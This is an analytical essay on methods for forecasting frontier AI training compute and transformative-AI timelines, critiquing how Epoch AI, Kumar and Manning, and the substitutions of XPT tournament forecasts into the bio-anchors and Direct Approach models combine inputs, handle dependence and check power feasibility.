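In a July 2024 staff forecast, the average 90th percentile for the number of models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 was 25. Epoch AI assumed in its aggressive scenario that 18% of notable models would be near the frontier, mainly to make the scenario consistent with that forecast.

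The same people answered both questions in March, so their paired answers could have shown whether those who expected high investment also expected many frontier models. Averaging the answers to each question separately discards that information. It would have been better still to ask a conditional question, such as how many models would be near the frontier if the largest cluster cost $30 billion, $200 billion or $1 trillion.

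### The power check as a constraint

The draft scenarios specified the largest cluster and the number of models separately, so the models could together need more electricity than the world could supply. To check this, Epoch AI added up the compute of every model projected for a given year. It calculated how many of the best chips would be needed to do that work if they ran all year, then multiplied by the power each chip would use.

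The total for 2030 was unreasonably high in both the median and aggressive drafts. Epoch AI therefore cut the largest cluster from roughly $300 billion to $200 billion in the median scenario and from roughly $2 trillion to $1 trillion in the aggressive one. After the cuts, training would need about 50 gigawatts (GW) in the median scenario and 700 GW in the aggressive one. Forecasts of power for all AI data centres in 2030 centred on about 100 GW. The highest estimate of total demand in a report by the research organisation RAND was around 700 GW, so the aggressive scenario would require training to take almost all of it. Epoch AI judged this plausible but unlikely.

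The check amounts to a constraint on several inputs at once:

investment in largest run × (all training compute ÷ largest run's compute) × power per dollar of hardware × share of the year in use ≤ power available for training

In the median scenario, all training together uses about five times as much compute as the largest run. The aggressive scenario has five times the median scenario's investment but needs 14 times its power, which implies that total training compute is about 14 times that of the largest run. The ratio is higher because there are many more models near the frontier.

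The size of the largest cluster is therefore not enough to judge whether a scenario is feasible. If the largest cluster costs $400 billion and all training uses twice the compute of the largest run, training would need about 40 GW. If the largest cluster costs $200 billion and all training uses 14 times the compute of the largest run, training on the same hardware and with the same run length would need about 140 GW, which would be much harder to supply.

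A simulation could apply the power limit in every run, with the available power as another uncertain input. When a run exceeded the limit, the program could shrink the clusters, remove some models, or both. Shrinking the clusters would lower the forecast for the largest training run, while removing smaller models would not. The program would leave runs within the limit unchanged, whereas reducing the median investment by hand lowers results even where power is plentiful.

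The cut also appears to break the trend that the median scenario is supposed to continue. Epoch AI describes the scenario as continuing historical growth of about 3-fold a year in investment and 4.6-fold a year in training compute. Investment starts at about $3 billion in early 2025, so 3-fold annual growth would bring it to $200 billion before the end of 2028. Reaching $200 billion in early 2030 requires only 2.3-fold annual growth. With the report's growth rates for price-performance and duration, training compute would then grow about 3.4-fold a year. Even the original $300 billion would have fallen short of the trend.

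### Interactions between investment, hardware and duration

The interactions that Epoch AI's model leaves out could widen or narrow the range for training compute, depending on their direction:

| Interaction | Dependence | Effect on the range |
|---|---|---|
| High investment pays for faster hardware improvement | Positive | Wider |
| High investment raises chip prices | Negative | Narrower |
| Faster hardware improvement makes long runs on old chips less attractive | Negative | Narrower |
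| Developers that cannot lengthen runs buy more chips instead | Negative | Narrower |

Competition for chips can raise prices within months, but designers need years to turn extra research money into better chips. Both effects could therefore occur at different times, and a forecast for next year should give more weight to the price effect than a forecast for 2030.

The third follows from how developers choose the length of a run. A developer that waits can train on better chips with better methods, so rapid progress discourages long runs on hardware that will soon be outdated. Epoch AI used this kind of reasoning to set its upper limit of about nine months. The fourth comes from Epoch AI's later work on training time, where it suggests that developers might respond to a limit on run length by building clusters faster or spreading a run across several clusters.

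Epoch AI treats hardware and duration as unimportant to the projected counts because uncertainty about these two inputs spans a factor of 3 to 10, while uncertainty about investment in 2030 spans a factor of about 300. The factor of 300 is hard to reconcile with the scenarios, whose investments differ by a factor of only 33.

Even a factor of 300 would not make the interactions negligible for training compute. In logs, dependence between investment and price-performance changes the variance by

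2 × correlation × σ of investment × σ of price-performance

so the effect grows as investment becomes more uncertain. Suppose the stated factors are 80% intervals of lognormal distributions, with a factor of 10 for price-performance and 3 for duration. The top of the 80% interval for training compute, divided by the bottom, is then:

| Uncertainty about investment | Correlation −0.3 | Independent | Correlation +0.3 |
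|---|---|---|---|
| 33-fold | 42 | 76 | 129 |
| 300-fold | 266 | 517 | 944 |

A correlation of −0.3 roughly halves the ratio in both rows. That value is not extreme. The correlation would be −0.33 if demand explained all the uncertainty about investment and affected chip prices as strongly as in the running example.

The sensitivity analysis could not detect this effect because it changed only one input at a time. Its conclusion is more convincing for the quantity it examined, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. Once the largest run is thousands of times above that threshold, doubling or halving that run's compute makes little difference to the count.

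### A forecast from the total supply of compute

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, made a similar forecast in April 2025 using a version of the chip-output formula. They projected the total compute used for AI and assumed that developers would use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes.

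In their simulation, the largest model takes between 5% and 50% of the training compute. If it takes half, at most two models can be that large, but if it takes 5%, up to 20 can be. The formula therefore links the number of models to their size. It cannot produce more training than the projected supply allows, which the other forecasting model could do until the power check, but it doesn't test whether any developer can afford its share.

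The growth rate of total compute was less certain than Kumar and Manning's simulation suggests. An earlier analysis of the AI industry implied 3.4-fold growth a year, with 2.25-fold from more and better chips and 1.5-fold from AI taking a larger share of them. Historical data on training implied 6.3-fold growth. They gave the first figure three times the weight of the second, which produced an average of about 4.1, and added random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5.

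The resulting 80% interval, about 3.5 to 4.8, contains neither source's estimate. Averaging the growth rates removed the disagreement between the sources, just as averaging experts' percentiles does. A linear pool would have used 3.4 in three-quarters of the runs and 6.3 in the rest, giving a standard deviation of about 1.3 even before adding uncertainty around each figure. Over four years, the difference between the two rates compounds to a factor of about 12.

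The two teams' forecasts for the total number of models above 10^26 FLOP were fairly close for 2026 but then diverged:

| End of year | April forecast, median (90% interval) | May forecast, median (conservative to aggressive) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 24 (12–38) | About 30 (10–80) |
| 2027 | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 81 (45–148) | – |
| 2029 | – | 235 (61–528) |

For the end of 2027, the May median is almost at the top of the April interval. One reason is that Kumar and Manning assumed that, from 2027, developers would use a larger share of their compute to run models and a smaller share to train them. This assumption reduces growth in training compute in 2027 from about 4.1-fold to 3.1-fold.

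Both teams tested their methods against past data, but neither test was demanding. Kumar and Manning fitted their model to data that included 2020 to 2023, and its 90% intervals contained every observed count from those years. Epoch AI used separate periods for fitting and testing. Its projections for 2024 missed by an average of 5 models when they used data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when they used data up to 2019. However, Epoch AI extrapolated training compute directly in this test instead of calculating it from investment, hardware and duration, so the test could not reveal errors in how the model combined those inputs.

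### What had happened by December 2026

The largest training runs have grown more slowly than the 4.6-fold annual trend. In October 2026, the *New York Times* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 FLOP, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That is about twice what Grok 4 used in 2025, while one year of growth on the trend would have given 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

This growth is slow, but neither forecast has clearly failed. Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2026 was two models above 10^27 FLOP, with a 90% interval of zero to five. Epoch AI's median scenario had models crossing that threshold about a year after the first model crossed 10^26, which would have put the 10^27 crossing in early 2026. Developers may also have trained larger models without disclosing it.

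Information from Anthropic suggests that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP may be lower than many people assumed. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

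Outside estimates had been higher. Vladimir Nesov had guessed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 models, but in the same discussion halved an estimate of the hardware used to train them. Nesov also pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have exceeded 10^26 without contradicting McCandlish's statement. Other companies may use more compute for similar models, since Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

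Such revisions matter because most leading developers keep their training compute secret. When a developer gives no details, Epoch AI may estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. If better algorithms let developers reach the same scores with less compute, that method will overestimate the compute of many models, and adding more models to the database would not remove the error.

The definition of a notable model has changed, which will also complicate any later check of the two teams' forecasts. When they were made, a training cost above $1 million was enough to qualify. Epoch AI now also requires the cost to be at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP should still qualify when the largest uses 10^27. But if the largest run reaches 2.8 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, a new model trained with 10^26 would use less than 0.04% of that compute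 and would have to qualify some other way. The published forecast of 235 could then look too high only because the database had stopped including such models.

### The share of spending that goes into one run

A shortage of money or chips probably did not limit the largest runs. Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre Amazon built for Anthropic has a capital cost of about $35 billion. That is more than the $30 billion the conservative scenario allowed for the largest cluster in 2030, although the estimate may include buildings and power equipment that the scenario left out.

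Hardware price-performance has also grown faster than the 2025 report assumed. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The equivalent figure in Kumar and Manning's lower growth estimate was 2.25-fold.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. At 35% utilisation, it could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 22 days and 4.5 × 10^27 in 100 days. Developers could therefore have trained much larger models than the known ones, but chose to use their hardware in other ways.

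Comparing the cost of a run with a developer's total spending shows how much room there is for that choice. An H100 rented at $2.40 an hour, the typical contract rent in April 2026, performs about 5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar at 35% utilisation. A run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore cost about $190 million, or roughly 0.5% of what Anthropic would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate.

Much of the rest goes to serving users and to research. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies use a lot of compute on experiments to find good training methods before committing to a large run. It also reports that Grok 4 was not judged much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, possibly because it lacked some of their algorithmic improvements. McCandlish attributed much of recent progress to better algorithms. A developer that can improve its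 models through better algorithms has less reason to devote a whole cluster to one run.

A forecast that starts from a company's total spending therefore needs another uncertain input:

largest training run = annual compute spending × FLOP per dollar × share of spending on the largest run

If experts thought the share could be anywhere from 0.5% to 10%, it would contribute a variance of about 1.4 in logs. The 33-fold range for investment contributes about 1.9, so the share would deserve nearly as much attention as investment. Kumar and Manning included shares for training and for the largest model, but they fixed the training share in each year and drew the largest model's share independently of the growth in compute.

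Epoch AI's staff forecast investment but based hardware prices on past trends, and Kumar and Manning relied on historical data and the earlier industry analysis. Neither team asked separate experts about prices and spending and then simulated both under one driver. With the full method, finance specialists would forecast spending at several levels of demand for AI, semiconductor specialists would forecast FLOP per dollar at the same levels, and people who know how developers allocate their chips would forecast the share.

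The conditional answers could change the forecast considerably. In the running example, demand had a coefficient of 0.6 for budgets and 0.3 for chip prices. If strong demand also led developers to reserve more chips for their users, the coefficient for the largest run's share might be −0.2. The net coefficient would be 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so demand one standard deviation above its median would raise budgets by 82% but the compute of the largest training run by only 11%.

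## Tournament forecasts used as inputs to compute models

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the same group of people forecast the price of computing and the cost of the largest AI experiment. Researchers later used these forecasts as inputs to two models of when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The tournament's questions did not quite match the inputs the models needed, and its forecasts of spending were far too low.

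### The tournament and its questions

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had accurate records on short-range questions, and 89 experts on AI and other threats to humanity. They worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and could revise their forecasts until 31 October. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views on the existential threats. The experts' forecasts of the cost of AI experiments, however, started well above the superforecasters' and fell after discussion.

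In question 46, tournament forecasters estimated how much "will be spent on compute in the largest AI experiment", including experiments with unreleased models. In question 47, they estimated "the lowest price, in 2021 US dollars, of 1 GFLOPS" (a billion FLOP per second) on any "widely-used processor", based on the chip's retail price at launch. Both questions covered the ends of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

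Forecasters gave a 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentile for each date. Each question that the models used had answers from only 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts, about six of whom specialised in AI.

Neither question mentioned a driver. Forecasters who expected an AI boom could account for it in both answers, but nobody asked them what chips would cost if the largest experiment cost $1 billion.

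### Substitution into the biological anchors model

Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the answers into the model from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which Epoch AI had also used in its 2022 projection. Cotra's comparisons with biology, such as the computing that a human brain performs by adulthood, give median requirements from about 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*. Cotra gave each comparison a weight and in effect combined them in a linear pool. The model then works out:

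probability by a given year = chance that the requirement is below (spending × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms)

The tournament had no question about the requirement, so Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution for it and replaced the other inputs. The aggressive column below combines cheap hardware, high spending and fast algorithmic progress, and the conservative column combines their opposites:

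| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters, median | Aggressive | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 3.8 × 10^18 | 7 × 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^18 | 3.6 × 10^17 |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 7.5 |
| Cost of the largest run at the start | $1 billion | $35 million | $70 million | $10 million |
| Years for spending to double | 2.5 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
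| Years for better algorithms to halve the requirement | 2–3.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Probability that the compute is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |

Cotra's starting values are for 2025 and the superforecasters' are for the end of 2024. The figures for algorithms come from a third question, about the efficiency of training image classifiers.

With the superforecasters' median inputs, the median date for transformative AI moved from Cotra's 2050 to about 2090. Most of the difference came from spending growth and, to a lesser extent, falling compute prices. The amount of compute that transformative AI requires could matter more than either. Hadshar points out that someone who thinks it needs much less than Cotra estimated could accept all the superforecasters' inputs and still expect transformative AI soon.

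### Substitution into the Direct Approach

In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar repeated the exercise with the Direct Approach, a model that Epoch AI released in May 2023. It estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws, formulas that predict how a language model's errors shrink as developers use more computing power and data. As the errors shrink, a judge has to read more of the language model's text to tell it from a human expert's.

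Epoch AI polled its own researchers on how much text a human judge should have to read before an AI model counts as transformative. The 80% interval was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, anchored on the length of a scientific paper. Epoch AI also polled for the slowdown factor, which is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal one, and the median was 53. At the medians, a human judge would need about 21,000 tokens and an ideal judge about 400. Epoch AI called the slowdown factor perhaps the most subjective input in the compute model.

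Each run draws the uncertain inputs independently, even though several came from polls of the same small group of researchers, so the simulation ignores any correlation between each researcher's answers to different questions. The model also keeps the price of a top chip at $5,000 however quickly spending grows.

Hadshar replaced three inputs. The price forecasts did not correspond to any input in this model, so they played no part:

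| Input or result | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run at the start | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Annual growth in spending | 34–91% | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% |
| Annual gain from better algorithms | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |
| Median year for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |

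The superforecaster and expert ranges for spending do not overlap with the default range, even though they are 90% intervals and the default is an 80% interval. Growth in spending explains the largest part of the change in dates, closely followed by algorithms. By 2036, spending would grow about 560-fold at the midpoint of the default range and threefold at the superforecasters' median rate of about 8.6% a year.

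### What the tournament's ranges measure

Hadshar describes the aggressive and conservative values as equivalent to a 90% confidence interval for the median estimate. Taken literally, this interval measures how much the group's median might change with a different sample of forecasters. It narrows as more forecasters take part, even if none of them has any useful information about 2050.

A footnote in the same post describes a different calculation, in which each range runs from the median of the forecasters' 5th percentiles to the median of their 95th percentiles. The range therefore shows how uncertain a typical forecaster was. It is wider than a confidence interval for the median, but it leaves out disagreement between forecasters, much as averaging their quantiles would.

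Forecasters disagreed widely. According to one team's summary, some multiplied current costs by a modest factor, while others expected spending to rise quickly towards the budgets of technology companies or the cost of national megaprojects. A median gives the view of the larger group and doesn't show how high the other group's figures were.

The effect on the width can be large. The typical superforecaster's range for the cost of the largest run in 2024 was $10–70 million. Suppose that 32 forecasters each gave a range of that width, and that their central estimates had a standard deviation of 1 in logs, an illustrative figure:

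| Type of 90% interval | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|
| Confidence interval for the group's median | 2 |
| Typical forecaster's own interval | 7 |
| Linear pool of all the forecasters | 46 |

With a median of $35 million, the 95th percentile of the linear pool would be about $240 million instead of $70 million.

The Direct Approach substitution narrowed the range again. Hadshar calculated low growth in spending from the 5th percentile for 2024 ($10 million) to the 5th percentile for 2050, and high growth from the 95th percentile for 2024 ($70 million) to the 95th percentile for 2050. The model accepts only one starting value, so both growth rates start from $35 million, which gives $176–528 million by 2050. The forecasters' own range for 2050 works out at about $50 million to $1 billion, so a 20-fold range shrank to a threefold one.

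A forecaster could avoid this by entering the distributions for 2024 and 2050 and calculating the growth rate between them in each run. That requires an assumption about whether people whose forecasts were too low for 2024 would also be too low for 2050.

### Setting every input to the same end

Hadshar's aggressive and conservative cases for Cotra's model each set all the inputs to the same end of their ranges, which treats the inputs as perfectly dependent. If the three questions behind them were independent, all three quantities would fall beyond their aggressive ends in only one run in 8,000.

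The effect is easiest to see for spending and price-performance. The tournament's starting values and growth rates imply a 90% range for each in 2050, about 20-fold for spending and 390-fold for FLOP per dollar. Multiplying the two gives the physical compute of the largest run, before any gain from algorithms. If both ranges are roughly lognormal, the width of the result depends on the correlation:

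| Dependence between spending and FLOP per dollar | Top ÷ bottom of the 90% interval for compute |
|---|---|
| Perfect, as in the combined cases | 8,000 |
| Independent | 800 |
| Correlation of −0.3 | 330 |

If demand is the main shared driver, the negative correlation is the most plausible of the three, although higher spending could eventually pay for better hardware. The aggressive case instead combines the highest spending with the cheapest chips.

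The forecasters' shared errors are a better argument for the combined cases. A group that underestimates interest in AI may also underestimate spending and progress in algorithms and hardware. These errors are probably not perfectly correlated, but the aggressive case could still be much more likely than one in 8,000.

The resulting 7% and 32% in Cotra's model also come from two scenarios and are not the ends of a distribution. Only the compute requirement varies within each calculation. Marius Hobbhahn, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, argued that the original model was overconfident because it used single values for important inputs such as the speed of algorithmic progress. A simulation that drew those inputs at random would give one overall probability for 2050 and a wider range of dates.

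### Unconditional answers in a conditional model

To forecast spending, Cotra imagined a company that had already spent $1 billion on a training run and had a chance of building a transformative model. Cotra called this possibility "an enormous incentive" and estimated that a company would pay about $100 billion for a single run by 2040. Cotra based the estimate on technology companies' cash, their ability to borrow and the likely ratio of a project's total cost to the cost of its final run.

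The tournament asked how much would be spent, without making that assumption. Some participants expected companies to cut costs, and others thought researchers had trained large models partly to show off. Their answers covered all the futures they considered possible, including many in which larger models were not worth the money.

Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance that AI disappoints and the largest training run in 2050 costs $200 million, and a 20% chance that AI succeeds and the largest run costs $100 billion. The forecaster's median is $200 million. Using this median in a model where transformative AI is within reach combines the spending from the future where AI disappoints with the future where it succeeds.

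Let s be spending and r the compute requirement. The model should use p(s | r), the distribution of spending at each level of the requirement, but the substitution uses p(s) at every level. If developers could train transformative AI fairly cheaply, early versions would probably earn more and attract more investment, so a low requirement would coincide with high spending. Because the model compares the two quantities, this negative dependence widens the range of dates and makes early ones more likely.

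The participants' other answers suggest that they would have rejected the models. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that transformative AI, defined as growth of more than 15% in world output in a single year, would arrive by 2070. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives about 35% and the Direct Approach gives 53%. Experts gave 16%, while the Direct Approach gives 65% with their inputs.

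Survey answers are an imperfect guide to what people believe. Superforecasters gave only a 3% chance of such growth by 2100, which is inconsistent with 3.75% by 2070. They also gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070. The survey defined this as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or would transform the world to a similar degree. Still, the gap between 3.75% and 53% is too large for small inconsistencies to explain.

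A conditional question would have suited the models better. The tournament could have asked, for example, how much the largest training run would cost in 2031 if, by 2030, AI products were earning $1 trillion a year and each tenfold increase in training compute had continued to improve them. Forecasters who consider that future unlikely can still say what companies would do in it.

### Outside forecasts as a check

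The substitutions are useful despite these problems. A model needs a value for every input, including those its author knows little about. Cotra considered the hardware forecasts the most likely to be "knowably mistaken" and had not interviewed hardware experts about them. She had given algorithmic progress the least attention of the model's four main components. Outside forecasters can show which of these inputs are questionable, and they have less reason than the model's author to adjust an input because they dislike the date it produces.

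From the comparison, Hadshar also found that the starting cost had little effect on the Direct Approach's results, while the growth rate of spending had a large effect. It therefore makes sense to start with spending growth when trying to resolve the difference between 2036 and 2065.

The superforecasters expected training efficiency to double every 1.6 years, a faster rate than Cotra's. Cotra had deliberately slowed the rate found in image classifiers, expecting progress on general AI to be harder. Hadshar applied a similar adjustment to the tournament's forecast, which lengthened the doubling time to 2.7 years, in the middle of Cotra's range, and removed the disagreement. Later evidence showed that frontier progress had been faster than the image-classifier data suggested, so the superforecasters' original forecast had differed from Cotra's in the right direction.

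Tournament forecasts are a reliable outside check only if the forecasters had good information. One of the tournament's teams reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty price data. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article that the question referred to, and some predicted future prices higher than those already available.

The tournament's forecasts were also not clearly better than simple extrapolation. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Individual participants did worse than a rule that continued the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend. This favours the Direct Approach's default inputs, which extrapolate past growth, although a trend is more reliable over two years than over thirty.

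### Spending on the largest run

Developers seldom publish the cost of a training run, so any comparison has to use estimates. The superforecasters' forecast of $35 million for the end of 2024 was probably already too low when they made it. Hadshar cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4 had cost $50 million to train by August 2022, two months before the tournament closed. The forecasters had some excuse, because OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4 and its cost was unclear.

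By early 2025, the forecasts were further off. Grok 3 used more than 10^26 FLOP. At the rents in the previous section, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $190 million, or roughly half that for a developer that owned its chips. Both figures are above the superforecasters' 95th percentile of $70 million. The same calculation puts Grok 4, released later that year, at $500 million to $1 billion, which is above even their 95th percentile for 2030, $250 million. Their median for 2030 was about $100 million.

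Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was much closer, though perhaps too high by up to a factor of two. Cotra had become less confident in it by 2022, after a fall in technology shares. Some of Cotra's forecasts for earlier years were clearly too high. Cotra thought a training run costing at least $20 million was quite likely by the end of 2020, but participants in the tournament put the cost of GPT-3, the leading language model of that year, at $4.6 million. The comparison is not exact, because Cotra allowed for larger unreleased runs.

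Epoch AI's original default inputs imply spending of about $160 million in 2025. In October 2023, Epoch AI raised the range for annual growth in spending from 34–91% to 146–246%, because it decided to follow the trend for all significant models instead of only the largest. The revised range implies spending of just over $500 million in 2025, which is within the estimated range for Grok 4. This revision and other changes, including faster algorithmic progress, brought the model's median date for transformative AI forward to 2029.

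### The price of compute

The price forecasts are harder to judge. In 2023, Hadshar compared them with Epoch AI's estimate that the best chips already provided about 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, six times the superforecasters' median for 2024 and nearly three times their aggressive value. Cotra's forecast of 3.8 × 10^18 for 2025 was much closer, so Hadshar concluded that it would be more accurate.

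However, the estimate appears to describe chips running at full speed, with no allowance for servers, networking or electricity. An H100 that cost $28,000 and ran at full speed for three years would provide about 3.4 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. Cotra's figure allowed for chips reaching only about half their peak speed, so it was a forecast of the compute developers would actually get per dollar. Epoch AI put this amount at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2023, and the H100 rental prices above imply 0.5–1 × 10^18, depending on whether the developer rents or owns.

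By this measure, Cotra's updated forecast was about four to eight times too high, and the superforecasters' forecast was about right. The superforecasters had been too pessimistic about the retail price of chips, but the conversion to FLOP per dollar seems to have left out some costs, and that omission roughly cancelled their error.

### Input errors and combination errors

Multiplying each forecaster's cost by FLOP per dollar gives an implied size for the largest training run, which is easier to check than either input:

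| Forecast or outcome | Cost | FLOP per dollar | Implied compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 inputs, for 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Cotra's updated hardware input, for 2025 | $1 billion | 3.8 × 10^18 | 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Superforecasters, for the end of 2024 | $35 million | 7 × 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Grok 4, 2025 (estimated) | $0.5–1 billion | 0.5–1 × 10^18 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |

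Cotra's original inputs came within about 20% of Grok 4's compute, partly because spending was somewhat too high and FLOP per dollar somewhat too low, and these errors offset each other. The 2022 update made the product less accurate. The superforecasters' figure is a twentieth of Grok 4's compute. Their earlier date explains part of the gap, and spending explains nearly all the rest. The formula is an identity, so these errors come from the inputs.

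Wrong inputs also explain most of the error in Cotra's dates. According to Astral Codex Ten, John Crox compared the growth rates in Cotra's model and its successor, Davidson's takeoff model, with later data from Epoch AI. Effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year in the two models, but 10.7-fold in the data. The models' rates for spending and price-performance were fairly close. Algorithms improved about 200% a year instead of 30%, which accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap on a log scale. When Crox put the new growth rates into Davidson's model, its median date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2043 to 2030.

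Modeling dependence better would have improved the median dates much less, since it mainly changes the spread. A superforecaster's forecast of 8.6% annual spending growth would still have led to a late date, whatever the correlation with chip prices. Conditional questions might have helped more, because they could have changed the spending forecast.

The combination errors mainly affected the ranges. Grok 4's estimated cost in 2025 was already within the superforecasters' upper tail for 2050, which reached about $1 billion. After the substitution into the Direct Approach, the top of the range for 2050 was $528 million, so the simulation assigned a low probability to spending that developers may have already exceeded in 2025.
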